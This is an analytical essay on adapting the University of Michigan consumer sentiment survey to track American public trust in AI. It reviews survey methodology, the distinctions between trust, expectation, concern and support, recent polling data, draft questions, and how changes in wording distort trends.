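# The Michigan consumer sentiment survey as a model for tracking public trust in AI

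## How the Michigan survey works and why it might be copied for AI

The Surveys of Consumers is a monthly survey in which researchers at the University of Michigan ask American adults about their finances and the economy. It began in 1946 and is the longest-running American survey of consumer confidence. The researchers compute the Index of Consumer Sentiment from the answers to five of the questions, on a scale where 1966 equals 100. In early December 2026 the index stood at 55.7, up from a final November reading of 51.5, according to Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026).

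People who study public opinion on AI have very little like this. Pollsters have asked the public many questions about AI, but they seldom ask a comparable sample the same question for years. One remedy would be to copy the Michigan design by writing a few questions about AI, keeping the wording fixed, asking them every month of a new random sample and some earlier respondents, and combining the answers into an index. Whether this would work depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook in an eighty-year-old survey.

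### Katona and the willingness to buy

George Katona (1901–1981), who founded the survey, was a Hungarian psychologist whose experience of inflation led him to economics. He earned a doctorate at Göttingen in 1921 and lived in Germany while its currency collapsed. His later colleague Richard Curtin said in a radio report carried by WUWM (2015) that the bank where Katona worked paid him at noon and gave him two hours off to spend the money because it was losing value so quickly.

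*Observing Attitudes, Intentions and Expectations (1945-1973)* (Edwards, 2011) traces Katona's ideas from his emigration to the United States in 1933. In a 1942 book on the war economy, Katona argued that more money and fewer goods make inflation possible, but that it happens only if people also expect prices to rise. He then interviewed businessmen about wartime price controls and found that firms under the same rules and market conditions set their prices differently. Businessmen with more cooperative attitudes to the controls had steadier prices.

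Katona later distinguished between a household's *ability* to buy, which depends on income and savings, and its *willingness* to buy, which depends on attitudes and determines how much of that ability it uses. A family with a steady income can put off buying a new car for a year because it fears layoffs, or buy one early because it feels secure. If millions of families put off the purchase in the same month, national spending falls before anybody's income has changed. Katona thought this could happen because the attitudes behind big decisions "change infrequently, radically, and simultaneously" across much of the population. Most economists of the time estimated consumption from income and had little use for a survey of feelings.

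When the Second World War ended, American households had saved heavily in war bonds, and the Federal Reserve wanted to know whether they were about to spend those savings all at once. Katona directed a national survey of their savings in 1946 and co-founded the Survey Research Center at Michigan the same year. The Federal Reserve wanted only financial figures. According to Curtin, as reported by KWIT (2015), Katona persuaded the officials that an interviewer could not knock on a door in Iowa and immediately ask for the balance of a savings account, and that the interviewer first had to build rapport by asking people how they felt. Edwards gives a different reason for the officials' later change of mind: Katona successfully disputed forecasts of a serious recession in 1949, and the Federal Reserve's staff then asked to see his data on what consumers planned to buy.

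The partnership did not last. The Federal Reserve wanted sales forecasts, and a committee that reviewed the Michigan work in 1955 concluded that people's plans to buy particular things predicted purchases while their general attitudes did not. The Census Bureau began surveying buying plans in 1959 with Federal Reserve money and stopped in 1973, after its series had failed to predict a fall in car sales. Today's index comes from a separate survey of general attitudes, which the Michigan group had been running since 1951 with money from private bodies such as the Ford Foundation.

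Accounts differ slightly on when the index began. *Consumer Confidence*, by the polling firm Langer Research Associates, dates it to 1952, when the survey went from annual to quarterly. Edwards writes that the Michigan group first published it in 1954 as the Index of Consumer Attitudes and renamed it in the 1960s. The survey has been monthly since 1978. Katona thought the index was not enough on its own, because he wanted to know *why* people had become more or less willing to buy. ICPSR, the data archive that holds the interviews, likewise recommends in *Survey of Consumer Attitudes and Behavior Series* that researchers judge willingness to buy from all the answers, especially those people give in their own words.

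### A month of the survey

Michigan's staff draw a random sample from a list of all postal addresses in the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia. They write to the people selected, who answer on the web. Interviewers went door to door until 1977 and telephoned from 1978 until 2024. The target is 900 to 1,000 interviews a month with adults aged 18 and over, according to *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release* (Hsu, 2024), in which the survey's director, Joanne Hsu, announced the move to the web.

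The survey's weekly target is 125 interviews with new respondents and 90 with returning ones, according to a summary of Michigan's technical documentation, *Surveys of Consumers Technical Report*, on Dominic Ricottone's wiki. At that target, about four in ten respondents have taken part before. When the survey was done by telephone, interviewers called people back six and twelve months after the first conversation, according to *How the consumer sentiment index is made*, by the radio reporters Wong and Woods, who sat in on the calls.

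Each respondent gets about 50 core questions on personal finances, business conditions and whether it is a good time to buy things, according to the University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers' *Survey Description*. In each of these areas the researchers also ask people to explain their opinions in their own words.

The survey publishes a preliminary reading in the middle of the month, based on about 420 interviews, and later a final one based on about 1,000, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers. The two can differ by more than the monthly changes that make headlines. The preliminary index for October 2026 was 46.3. The final October figure must have been 48.0, which is 1.7 points higher, because the Austrian magazine trend's *Michigan-Konsumklima steigt auf 51,5 Punkte* (2026) reports that the index rose 3.5 points to a final 51.5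 in November. November's revision was only half a point. Some of the difference between readings is due to chance. In a simple random sample, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of almost 5 points either way with 420 people and about 3 with 1,000.

Only five of the 50 questions enter the index. The exact wording is in the University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers' *Index Calculations*; in paraphrase they are these:

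| Question | Whose situation | Present or future |
|---|---|---|
| Are you and your family better or worse off financially than a year ago? | The household's | Present |
| Will you be better off, worse off or about the same a year from now? | The household's | Future |
| Will the country have good or bad times financially in the next twelve months? | The country's | Future |
| Over the next five years, is the country likelier to have continuous good times, or periods of widespread unemployment or depression? | The country's | Future |
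| Is now a good or a bad time to buy major household items? | People's in general | Present |

For each question, the researchers subtract the percentage of unfavourable answers from the percentage of favourable ones and add 100. They then scale the sum of the five scores to the 1966 base period to get the headline index. They also publish the two questions about the present as an index of current conditions and the other three as an index of expectations. These two indices can move in opposite directions, which the headline index alone does not show. The University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers' *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026) reports that current conditions fell from 50.9 in September to 44.7 in the preliminary October reading, while expectations rose from 46.3 to 47.3 and the headline index fell by 1.8 points.

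### Some survey terms

Michigan uses a *probability sample*. The researchers draw people at random from a list that covers the population, so that each person has what the *AmeriSpeak Technical Overview*, published by the survey organisation NORC, calls a "known, non-zero probability" of selection. Knowing that probability lets a statistician work out how far the sample is likely to differ from the public. An *opt-in sample* consists of people who signed up to answer surveys. Nobody knows what chance a given adult had of signing up, so the pollster has to adjust the sample afterwards, by age or education for example, and hope that the volunteers in each group think like everyone else in it. There is some reason to doubt this in a survey about AI, since people who volunteer for online questionnaires may well be more comfortable with computers than their neighbours.

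A second choice is whether to interview the same people again. In a *repeated cross-section*, researchers question different people each time. Suppose 40 percent of respondents trust AI systems in March and 45 percent in April. Perhaps five people in a hundred gained trust and nobody lost it, or 25 gained it and 20 lost it. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a *panel*, in which they interview the same people again, but not with a repeated cross-section. However, panel members may drop out or start to answer differently because of earlier interviews. Michigan runs a *rotating panel*, a compromise in which each round mixes new respondents with earlier ones, who leave after a set number of interviews.

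A survey's *mode* is how people answer it, such as in person, by telephone, on the web or on paper. In a 2024 survey for the Pew Research Center, 2,535 people answered online, 2,764 on paper and 327 by telephone. Mode matters because the same person may give a more positive answer to a friendly interviewer than on a web page.

### The missing series on AI

In April 2025, researchers led from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Purdue University reviewed survey findings on AI in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025). They reported "a striking lack of high-quality longitudinal data", meaning data that follow opinion over time. They knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States. The closest equivalents were a German project called MeMo:KI and three British government series.

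Dreksler and colleagues' database held about 1,800 questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023, but the results are hard to compare. In January 2023, 46 percent of Americans in one survey thought AI would do equal amounts of harm and good. In October of that year, 49 percent in another survey thought the risks outweighed the benefits and 34 percent thought the reverse, which leaves at most 17 percent for all middling or undecided answers. A large part of the public may have made up its mind in those nine months, but differences in the questions could also explain the figures, and there is no way to tell from two snapshots. Dreksler and colleagues note that changing the terminology, or the time horizon in a question about automation, can shift the answers considerably.

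A year later, comparable long-run opinion data on AI were still rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*. It names two exceptions, both from the polling firm YouGov. In one series, YouGov has asked working Americans since 2021 how worried they are that their type of work could be automated in their lifetime. In the other, it asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Both series are useful, but each has only one question, asked twice a year. Dreksler and colleagues count only 460 to 568 working adults in each wave of the automation series up to early 2025.

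Surveying twice a year may be too infrequent. In one survey that did keep its wording the same, cited by Dreksler and colleagues, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. That looks like the kind of sudden, widely shared change that Katona thought typical of important attitudes, but two readings are too few to date it to a month or connect it to an event. Michigan's own interviews also show a quick change. About 13 percent of consumers now bring up AI without prompting, up from virtually none a year earlier, Hsu said in the University of Michigan's *What Americans are telling economists about AI, inflation and the economy* (2026). Some of them expect AI to lift the economy and their investments, and others fear for jobs, so the figure measures how much AI is on people's minds and can rise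 whether trust rises, falls or stays the same.

### The argument for copying the design

Katona's reasoning applies fairly well to AI. Whether people use an AI system depends partly on whether they can get it and whether it works, and partly on whether they are willing to rely on it. Engineers and accountants can measure availability and performance, but measuring willingness requires asking people. The Michigan questions also separate a person's own household from the country, which is worth copying because opinion on AI divides along that line. Dreksler and colleagues report that in May 2023, 64 percent of British adults expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14 percent were worried about their current job.

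Michigan's staff list 19 other countries and territories with surveys modeled on theirs, including Austria and Taiwan. These surveys show that the design can be used in other places, but they all cover consumers and the economy, so it remains an open question whether the design would work for a different subject such as AI.

Stated in full, the case for an AI version has four premises:

1. The same words measure the same attitude over time.
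2. Each sample represents the same population, and researchers question it in the same way.
3. Adding up the answers gives one meaningful number.
4. That number carries information about something beyond the survey.

If all four hold, a monthly AI index modeled on the Michigan survey would show how the public's view of AI is changing, and those changes would be worth knowing about.

The premises about wording and sampling do the basic work. Any movement in a survey series has several possible sources:

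*observed change = change in opinion + change in what the questions measure + change in who answers and how + chance*

Statisticians can estimate the size of the last term from the sample itself, but they cannot do that for the two middle terms, so the design has to keep both at or near zero. Michigan does this by using the same wording and the same target population every month. A 14-point jump like the one in 2023 would show up even with a fairly careless method, but a monthly index usually moves by only one or two points, and a reworded question could account for all of that change.

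To measure a trend, a survey needs only to keep its errors constant, which is easier than eliminating them. A question that nudges everyone slightly towards "worried" gives the wrong level of worry, but if the nudge is equally strong every month, it cancels out when one month is subtracted from the next. The same is true of a sample that always misses the same sort of person, provided that person's opinions move roughly in step with everyone else's. An error that changes size ruins the trend, so the premise about wording requires more than an unchanged questionnaire. Researchers can keep the words "artificial intelligence" in the same place every month, but they can't control what people think of when they read them.

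The premise that the answers can be added up is needed only for an index. Without it, one could still publish the five questions as separate lines on a chart, but there would be no single headline number. Michigan justifies the sum with Katona's theory, in which all five questions, though they seem varied, are supposed to reflect willingness to buy. An AI index would need its own justification, a single disposition that every answer reflects.

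For information beyond the survey, Michigan's researchers can point to consumer spending and to the inclusion of their expectations measures in the Leading Indicator Composite Index, which the Department of Commerce created to gauge where the American economy is heading. An AI index has no such obvious outside measure. It might predict how many people adopt AI systems, or how they vote on regulating them. These could easily move in opposite directions, so a survey designer would have to decide which one the survey is meant to predict before writing any questions.

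## What an AI index would measure: trust, expectation, concern or support

Katona wanted to measure one thing, a household's willingness to buy, but polls about AI measure at least four, which headlines tend to merge into "attitudes to AI". *Trust* is willingness to rely on a system, an *expectation* is a belief about what will happen, *concern* is worry about harm, and *support* is approval of further development.

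Many people hold these attitudes in combinations that a single question would hide. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults about excitement and concern separately in March 2026, and found 35 percent at least somewhat excited about AI and 80 percent at least somewhat concerned. The two figures add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent of adults must be both. Expectation and concern also differed. In the same poll, 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete.

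Support is harder to define because people can approve of a technology and still want it to arrive more slowly. In an early American survey, 41 percent of respondents supported the development of AI and 22 percent opposed it (GovAI, *Topline questionnaire*). Recent pollsters ask more about speed. In September 2026, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). An index of support would have to specify whether it measures approval of AI or of its current pace.

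A bookkeeper might use a chatbot every day and act on most of what it tells her, yet expect AI to cut the number of jobs and want its development slowed down. Her views are consistent. She trusts the chatbot because it does her work well, and for the same reason she expects employers to need fewer bookkeepers. A pollster who asked only one question would class her as an enthusiast or an opponent, depending on the question.

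Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, and that the heaviest users of AI want it too.

### What trust means

Researchers had to define trust in machines long before chatbots, because pilots and factory operators already worked with automatic systems. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Vulnerability matters because someone with little to lose, such as a person asking a chatbot for a birthday poem, needs little trust.

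Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. Beliefs about a system shape that attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if nothing gets in the way. The bookkeeper may believe that the chatbot usually gets tax rules right, trust it, intend to use it for a tax return, and then find that her employer forbids it. Another much-cited definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, places trust one step later, at the intention, as a willingness to be vulnerable to what somebody else does. "Willingness to rely" is closer to this second definition and is also the natural counterpart of Katona's willingness to buy.

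On either definition, using AI is not the same as trusting it. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) notes that earlier reviews warn against treating reliance as a direct measure of trust.

Researchers can also mix an expectation into a trust score. *From tools to thieves* (2025) averaged responses to three statements into a trust index, and one of the statements was "I believe that AI will have a positive effect on most people". The bookkeeper might well disagree with that and still rely on AI all day. If more people came to expect job losses, the index could fall without anybody becoming less willing to rely on an AI system. The study also measured willingness separately, by asking how willing people were to rely on information from AI, depend on its decisions and share their data or feelings with it.

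### More use without much more trust

Between April and November 2025, the share of American adults who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 15 to 21 percent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The share who never used it fell from about half to 38 percent. In November, NORC also asked how much people trusted the information AI provides. Five percent had a lot of trust, 45 percent some, 31 percent not much and 19 percent none.

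Eighty percent of daily users had at least some trust in AI, compared with 20 percent of people who never used it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but people who already trusted AI may have taken it up first. If familiarity does build trust, the national figure should have risen during 2025. If each group's trust had been at its November level all along, the growth in use since April would have raised the share with at least some trust from 43 to 50 percent. NORC cannot check whether it did, because it asked about trust only once.

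Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 22 percent of adults in April 2025 thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. When Quinnipiac repeated the question in March 2026, the figure was 21 percent. Over the same period, the share who had used AI tools to research something rose from 37 to 51 percent. Quinnipiac changed its list of activities between the polls, so the size of that rise is uncertain, but NORC also found an increase.

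The flat result is only weak evidence against NORC's explanation. "Most of the time" is a stricter standard than "some trust", and even among people who used AI tools very often, only 43 percent met it in 2025. Because the gap between users and non-users is so modest, growth in use like NORC's would have added about three points to Quinnipiac's figure, and two polls of roughly 1,500 people each could miss a change that small. The polls do show that many people use AI a great deal without trusting it much. In 2025, 55 percent of Quinnipiac's most frequent users trusted its information only some of the time or hardly ever.

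NORC's survey also shows that trust differs from expectation. Of the adults with at least some trust in AI's information, 39 percent expected AI to make American society worse over the next 20 years. Half of all adults had that much trust, so about one adult in five trusted the information but expected AI to make society worse. Among daily users, 31 percent expected AI to make society worse.

### Whether more trust would be good news

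Quinnipiac academics have interpreted low trust in AI differently. In 2025 the computer scientist Brian O'Neill called it "reassuring", a sign of healthy scepticism. A year later his colleague Chetan Jaiswal called wide use alongside low trust a striking contradiction. A poll cannot show whether the public should trust AI more, because that depends on how good the systems are.

People's trust in a system can differ from its *trustworthiness*, which is how well it does what they rely on it to do. Lee and See call the match between the two *calibration*. People who trust a system beyond its abilities overtrust it, and people who trust it less than its abilities warrant distrust it. Both can cause problems. When the automatic navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. A survey of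 the ship's officers the day before would presumably have found high trust in the navigation system. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and risked losing the benefits of using them.

A rise in an AI trust index would therefore be good news only if the systems deserved the added trust. Some evidence suggests that people can adjust their trust to fit the system. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-question trust scale on which people's scores changed when researchers changed how trustworthy the system was. Feedback is harder to get outside an experiment. Only 20 percent of Americans say it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). The other 80 percent may have to rely on reputation, and an advertising campaign could then raise the index as effectively as a better product.

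Quinnipiac came close to isolating the problem in March 2026 by asking people to suppose that an AI tool had proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Three percent would rely on the AI alone, 14 percent on the human alone and 81 percent on both. O'Neill interpreted these answers as a lack of trust. That seems right for the 14 percent, who chose the less accurate reader, but the 81 percent may have reasoned that two readers can catch each other's mistakes.

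Katona could mostly ignore whether consumers' optimism was justified, because a car bought out of misplaced optimism still counts towards national spending. An AI index meant only to forecast adoption could likewise ignore whether people's trust was justified. But governments and companies would be tempted to treat a higher number as progress, so a trust series should be published with a measure of the systems' accuracy, ideally on the same tasks.

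### The companies and governments behind the systems

Trust in a chatbot's answers is also different from trust in the people who build or regulate it. In Quinnipiac University's second 2026 poll titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, 24 percent of adults had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none at all. When NORC asked about trust in AI's information, using nearly the same answer scale, 50 percent chose one of the top two answers. Different pollsters ran the two surveys ten months apart, but the gap is wide. It makes sense, because the bookkeeper can check the chatbot's arithmetic against her own but can't know what the company does with her conversations.

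"Companies" can mean different things in a question about trust. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. "Businesses" here includes the respondent's bank and employer as well as AI developers.

Survey questions about government and AI mostly concern regulation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) separates confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively from confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The Next Web (2026) reports that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in the companies. Since two-thirds of Americans also want more regulation, many of them must want rules from a government they do not expect to regulate well.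 A political scandal could further lower confidence in the regulator without changing what people think of AI systems. The trust question in an AI index should therefore name AI systems or their output, and questions about institutions should be kept separate.

### Questions people can answer

In the first Michigan question, respondents say whether they are better or worse off financially than a year ago, which they know better than any economist does. In the second, they forecast their own finances for the next year, and a researcher can check the forecast by interviewing the same household twelve months later.

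Some AI questions share both properties. People roughly know whether they acted on a chatbot's answer last week without checking it, and usage records could in principle confirm it. They can also say how willing they are to rely on a system they use, but the 38 percent of adults in NORC's survey who never used AI can only judge it by its reputation. Workers have some idea whether their job is at risk in the next year, and a year later they will know whether they lost it, though perhaps not whether AI was the reason.

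Longer forecasts are much harder to check. Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years. NORC's question about society in 20 years cannot be checked until 2045, and by then people may still disagree about what "better" meant. Answers to such questions are useful as a record of the public's current mood.

Expectations of catastrophe are especially hard to measure and to check against events. GovAI asked how likely it was that harmful consequences of AI would seriously affect at least a tenth of the world's population within ten years. The most common choice was the band around 50 percent, but 11 percent of respondents put the chance below 5 percent and 8 percent put it above 95 percent. Asked how large the impact would be, 15 percent said they did not know, compared with 7 percent for natural disasters, which are more familiar. A decade without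 an AI catastrophe would prove little, because that could easily happen whether the true chance had been 5 percent or 50. The answer bands also hide large changes at the low end, since a respondent whose estimate rose fourfold, from 1 to 4 percent, would still choose the bottom band.

Concern about catastrophe is easier to measure, because people know whether they are worried. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This figure doesn't measure how likely they think that is, because a person can be very concerned about a small chance of something terrible.

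### Translating Michigan's five questions

The draft questions below stay as close as possible to Michigan's originals. Each keeps the same time horizon and the same subject (the household, the country or people in general).

| Michigan's subject | Draft AI question | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Household finances compared with a year ago | Over the past year, has AI made you and your family better off or worse off, or has it made no difference? | First-hand knowledge of the answer |
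| Household finances a year from now | A year from now, will AI have made you and your family better off or worse off, or will it have made no difference? | A forecast that anyone can check |
| Good or bad times in the country over twelve months | Over the next twelve months, will AI do more good or more harm to the country as a whole? | Economic statistics to compare with the answers |
| Good times or widespread unemployment over five years | Over the next five years, is AI likelier to bring the country steady benefits or periods of serious harm? | A bad outcome that people have lived through |
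| A good or bad time to buy major household items | Is now a good or a bad time for people to start relying on AI for important tasks? | A purchase, with a price and a reason to wait |

The first draft turns a comparison into a claim about causes. People can see that their income fell, but a laid-off worker may not know whether AI contributed to the layoff, and someone whose bank used AI to reject a loan application may never find out that AI was involved.

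The second draft has the same weakness, and researchers have already tried something like it. In a December 2024 survey for the Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2025), about 10 percent of respondents expected AI to worsen their finances within a year, and about 21 percent within one to five years. In the same month, 22 percent of Michigan's respondents expected to be worse off in five years for any reason at all. *Shaping the Future of Work* considers the match consistent with AI being a major factor in that pessimism. The evidence is thin, because the two surveys questioned different people, and someone who expects AI to cost them money may still expect to be better off overall, thanks to a promotion or a paid-off mortgage.

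Answers to the third draft cannot be checked against a common standard, because no official statistic measures the good that AI has done. Respondents to Michigan's question may also disagree about the economy, but their answers can later be compared with unemployment and growth figures to see who was closer. A designer could ask only about jobs, which the government does count, but that would leave out medicine, schooling and everything else.

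Michigan's five-year question contrasts "continuous good times" with "widespread unemployment or depression". When the survey began, most adults remembered the 1930s, so they had a shared idea of what a depression was. People have no shared idea of "serious harm" from AI, so one respondent may think of layoffs and another of a rogue system. Naming examples in the question would help, but they should not include catastrophe. People can more or less forecast harms like layoffs but not a catastrophe, and the answers would mix the two.

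The "good time to buy" question is the hardest to adapt to AI because it depends on timing. A refrigerator costs a lot, and a household can often put off buying one until prices or interest rates fall. In June 1986, 30 percent of respondents gave low interest rates as a reason it was a good time to buy, whereas practically nobody did in March 1982, according to CEIC's *United States Consumer Sentiment Index*, a commercial copy of Michigan's data. Timing matters little with a chatbot, because most people can try one for free and stop the next day.

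Asking whether it is a good time to pay for an AI subscription would keep Michigan's focus on a purchase, but it would mostly measure what people think of the price. Asking whether it is a good time for the country to press ahead with AI would measure support. The version in the table is about reliance, so it comes closest to measuring trust, but the answer "a bad time" is ambiguous. An optimist might give it because they expect much better systems next year, and an opponent because they think no time would be good. Michigan's practice of asking people to explain their answers would help. In the University of Michigan's *Consumer Sentiment Questionnaire* (2015), the follow-up on household finances is "Why do you say so?", and an AI survey would need the same question.

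The University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers lets academic, government and non-profit researchers use its questionnaire under a Creative Commons licence, but the licence does not cover sharing adapted versions. Anyone whose questions stay this close to the original should ask for permission first.

Even with permission, the set would mostly measure expectations. The first four draft questions are about AI's effects, only the fifth comes close to measuring trust, and none is about concern or support. Katona could infer willingness to buy without asking about it, because people who feel secure spend more. Trust in AI can't be inferred from expectations in the same way, since the bookkeeper expects job losses because the systems are good enough to rely on.

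Quinnipiac's repeated questions show that trust and expectations can change by very different amounts. On Michigan's scoring, with "most" and "almost all of the time" counted as favourable, the score for trust fell from 47 in April 2025 to 45 in March 2026, while the score for the question about the number of jobs fell from 57 to 37. An average of the two would have fallen by 11 points and hidden this difference. A designer who wants to track trust should therefore add a direct question about it, such as Quinnipiac's, along with one each on concern and support, and report each separately from the five translated questions.

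## Keeping the questions the same

Once a designer has chosen the questions, the Michigan approach is to keep them unchanged. *Fixed wording* means keeping five things the same in every round: the sentence that respondents answer, which pollsters call the *stem*; any definition that comes with it; the answer options; their order; and the question's place in the interview.

Pew Research Center often shuffles the answer options at random for each respondent. According to its *Writing Survey Questions*, people tend to pick answers near the top of a list on a web page and the ones they heard last on the telephone. Shuffling spreads this tendency evenly across the options. A survey that shuffles its options has to keep the shuffling rule the same.

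Suppose the wording of a question adds 5 points to the share of people who call themselves concerned about AI, and true concern rises from 40 to 44 percent. If the wording stays the same, the survey shows 45 and then 49 percent, which is the correct 4-point rise. If the pollster improves the question between the two rounds so that it adds only 1 point, the survey shows 45 percent both times and misses the rise, even though the second reading is more accurate than the first.

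Any of the five elements can change the size of the bias. In 2005, 51 percent of Pew's respondents favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but 44 percent favoured letting doctors assist them in "committing suicide". In 2002, 34 percent wanted President Bush to concentrate on foreign policy rather than domestic policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism" in the answer options, 52 percent chose that option.

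The effect of a question's position is easier to overlook. In December 2004 and December 2008, Pew asked people whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, and asked some of them just beforehand whether they approved of Bush. Among those who answered the Bush question first, dissatisfaction rose from 57 to 88 percent, or 31 points. Among the others it rose from 51 to 78 percent, or 27 points. A pollster who had changed the order between the two surveys would have reported a rise of either 21 or 37 points, depending on which order came first. Keeping the order fixed may not cancel the bias completely, since the two trends still differ by 4 points, although chance could explain a difference that small.

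Many breaches are accidental. *The Laws of Studying Societal Change* (Smith, 2005) describes an international survey in which one country's staff copied a questionnaire from A4 onto shorter American paper and lost the last item on a list. It also describes a Detroit study in which answers to an open question seemed to have changed a good deal between 1955 and 1971. When the 1971 coders sorted the 1955 answers by their own rules, the differences disappeared. An AI survey that copies Michigan's "Why do you say so?" would therefore have to keep the original answers so that later staff can sort them again.

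### Five ways to ask about AI

In November 2026, Our World in Data published a comparison by the economist Max Roser of five surveys of American adults from that year, all with probability samples. The comparison, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), gives an idea of how much wording can change answers about AI.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 34 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, 55 percent expected more harm than good, and the other 11 percent gave neither answer. In Pew's June survey, 9 percent were more excited than concerned about AI, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 37 percent chose a middle answer. If the two were joined into one series, the share of people with a positive view would appear to fall by nearly three-quarters in three months.

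The middle option probably explains much of this. Gallup offered one too, and it also found only 9 percent positive. But the negative share is almost the same in Pew's survey as in Quinnipiac's. If the middle option were the whole explanation, about 25 of the 37 percent in Pew's middle group would have to lean towards optimism and only about 3 towards pessimism. More likely the two questions also measure different things. Someone can feel as much concern as excitement and still expect AI to do more good than harm. To isolate the middle option's effect, a pollster would have to offer it to only a random half of a sample.

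Roser concludes only that all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, and that holds up. Wording changed the ratio of negative to positive views from about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's poll to almost six to one in Pew's, but it did not reverse it. This agreement is of little help to a monthly series, where the changes that matter are a point or two.

### Pew's question about concern and excitement

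In November 2021 Pew asked 10,260 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It has repeated the question five times. Pew Research Center (2026) lists all six readings, in percent:

| Survey | More excited | More concerned | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18 | 37 | 45 |
| December 2022 | 15 | 38 | 46 |
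| July–August 2023 | 10 | 52 | 36 |
| August 2024 | 11 | 51 | 38 |
| June 2025 | 10 | 50 | 38 |
| June 2026 | 9 | 52 | 37 |

Nearly all the movement happened in the seven and a half months between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when concern rose by 14 points. Pew questioned about 11,000 people in each survey, so chance could account for only about 2 of those points. Concern has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

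Pew did not change the question between the two surveys. The questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2023) shows that both times people read the same definition of AI, said how much they had heard or read about it, and then answered the question about concern, with the same options in the same rotation. A change in wording therefore cannot explain the rise, though people may have had something different in mind when they read "AI" in the second survey.

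The middle option affected how much change Pew measured. The share who felt both equally fell by 10 points and the excited share by 5, so most of the net movement was out of the middle. If Pew had made everyone choose a side, some of those people would presumably have called themselves concerned in 2022, and the rise in concern would have looked smaller.

The 2021 reading needs more care because the question's wording, the placement of the definition and the preceding question had all changed by December 2022. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and defined the term in the question itself. Half the respondents had just judged whether technology had been good for society, and the other half whether science had (Pew Research Center, 2022). In December 2022, Pew shortened the phrase to "artificial intelligence (AI)" and moved the definition to the preceding question,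 which now asked how much people had heard about AI (Pew Research Center, 2023). Only the answer options and their rotation stayed the same. Pew includes the 2021 figures in the trend, with a footnote on the wording.

Concern was 37 percent under the old version and 38 percent under the new one. This small difference doesn't show that the rewording had no effect, because the new wording could have lowered measured concern by 5 points while actual concern rose by 6. The excited share fell from 18 to 15 percent, which is more than chance would usually produce in samples this large. Either the public had become a little less excited or the new question drew fewer excited answers, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

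With the wording used in 2021, about twice as many Americans said they were mostly concerned as said they were mostly excited. This fits Roser's broader comparison, in which the ratio rose from two to one to more than five to one. That comparison is reliable mainly because the ratio was still only about 2.5 to one in December 2022, when the new wording was already in use. But the 2021 reading cannot show that opinion stood still during 2022, or when the rise began.

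Pew could have avoided the problem by giving the old wording to a random half of its 11,004 respondents in December 2022. It often splits its samples this way for other purposes. Running the comparison now would be less useful because the effect of the wording in 2026 may differ from its effect in 2022.

The wording has changed slightly since. Pew now interviews some people by telephone, and the telephone script says "also known as AI" because an interviewer cannot read a bracket aloud (Pew Research Center, 2025). This is unlikely to matter much. The preceding question was still the same in August 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2025). Pew has so far released only some of the questions from the June 2026 survey, so outsiders cannot check what came just before this one. A public tracker should publish the full questionnaire with every reading.

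### The 1986 reading test

Changes that seemed too small to matter once disrupted a much larger series than Pew's. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a national sample of American schoolchildren in reading and other subjects. In 1986, the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds were far lower than in 1984. The 17-year-olds' scores fell by the equivalent of about two years of normal progress.

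The test's own staff did not believe the drop was real. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the scores of 13-year-olds had not fallen, results in other subjects looked normal, and neither the states nor the publishers of other tests had seen anything similar. The staff checked the sampling and the statistics. They even considered whether the Challenger space shuttle explosion, which happened on a day of testing, had upset the children. In their technical report, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling and scaling. They suspected the many small changes in how the test was given, but could not estimate their effect from the data they had.

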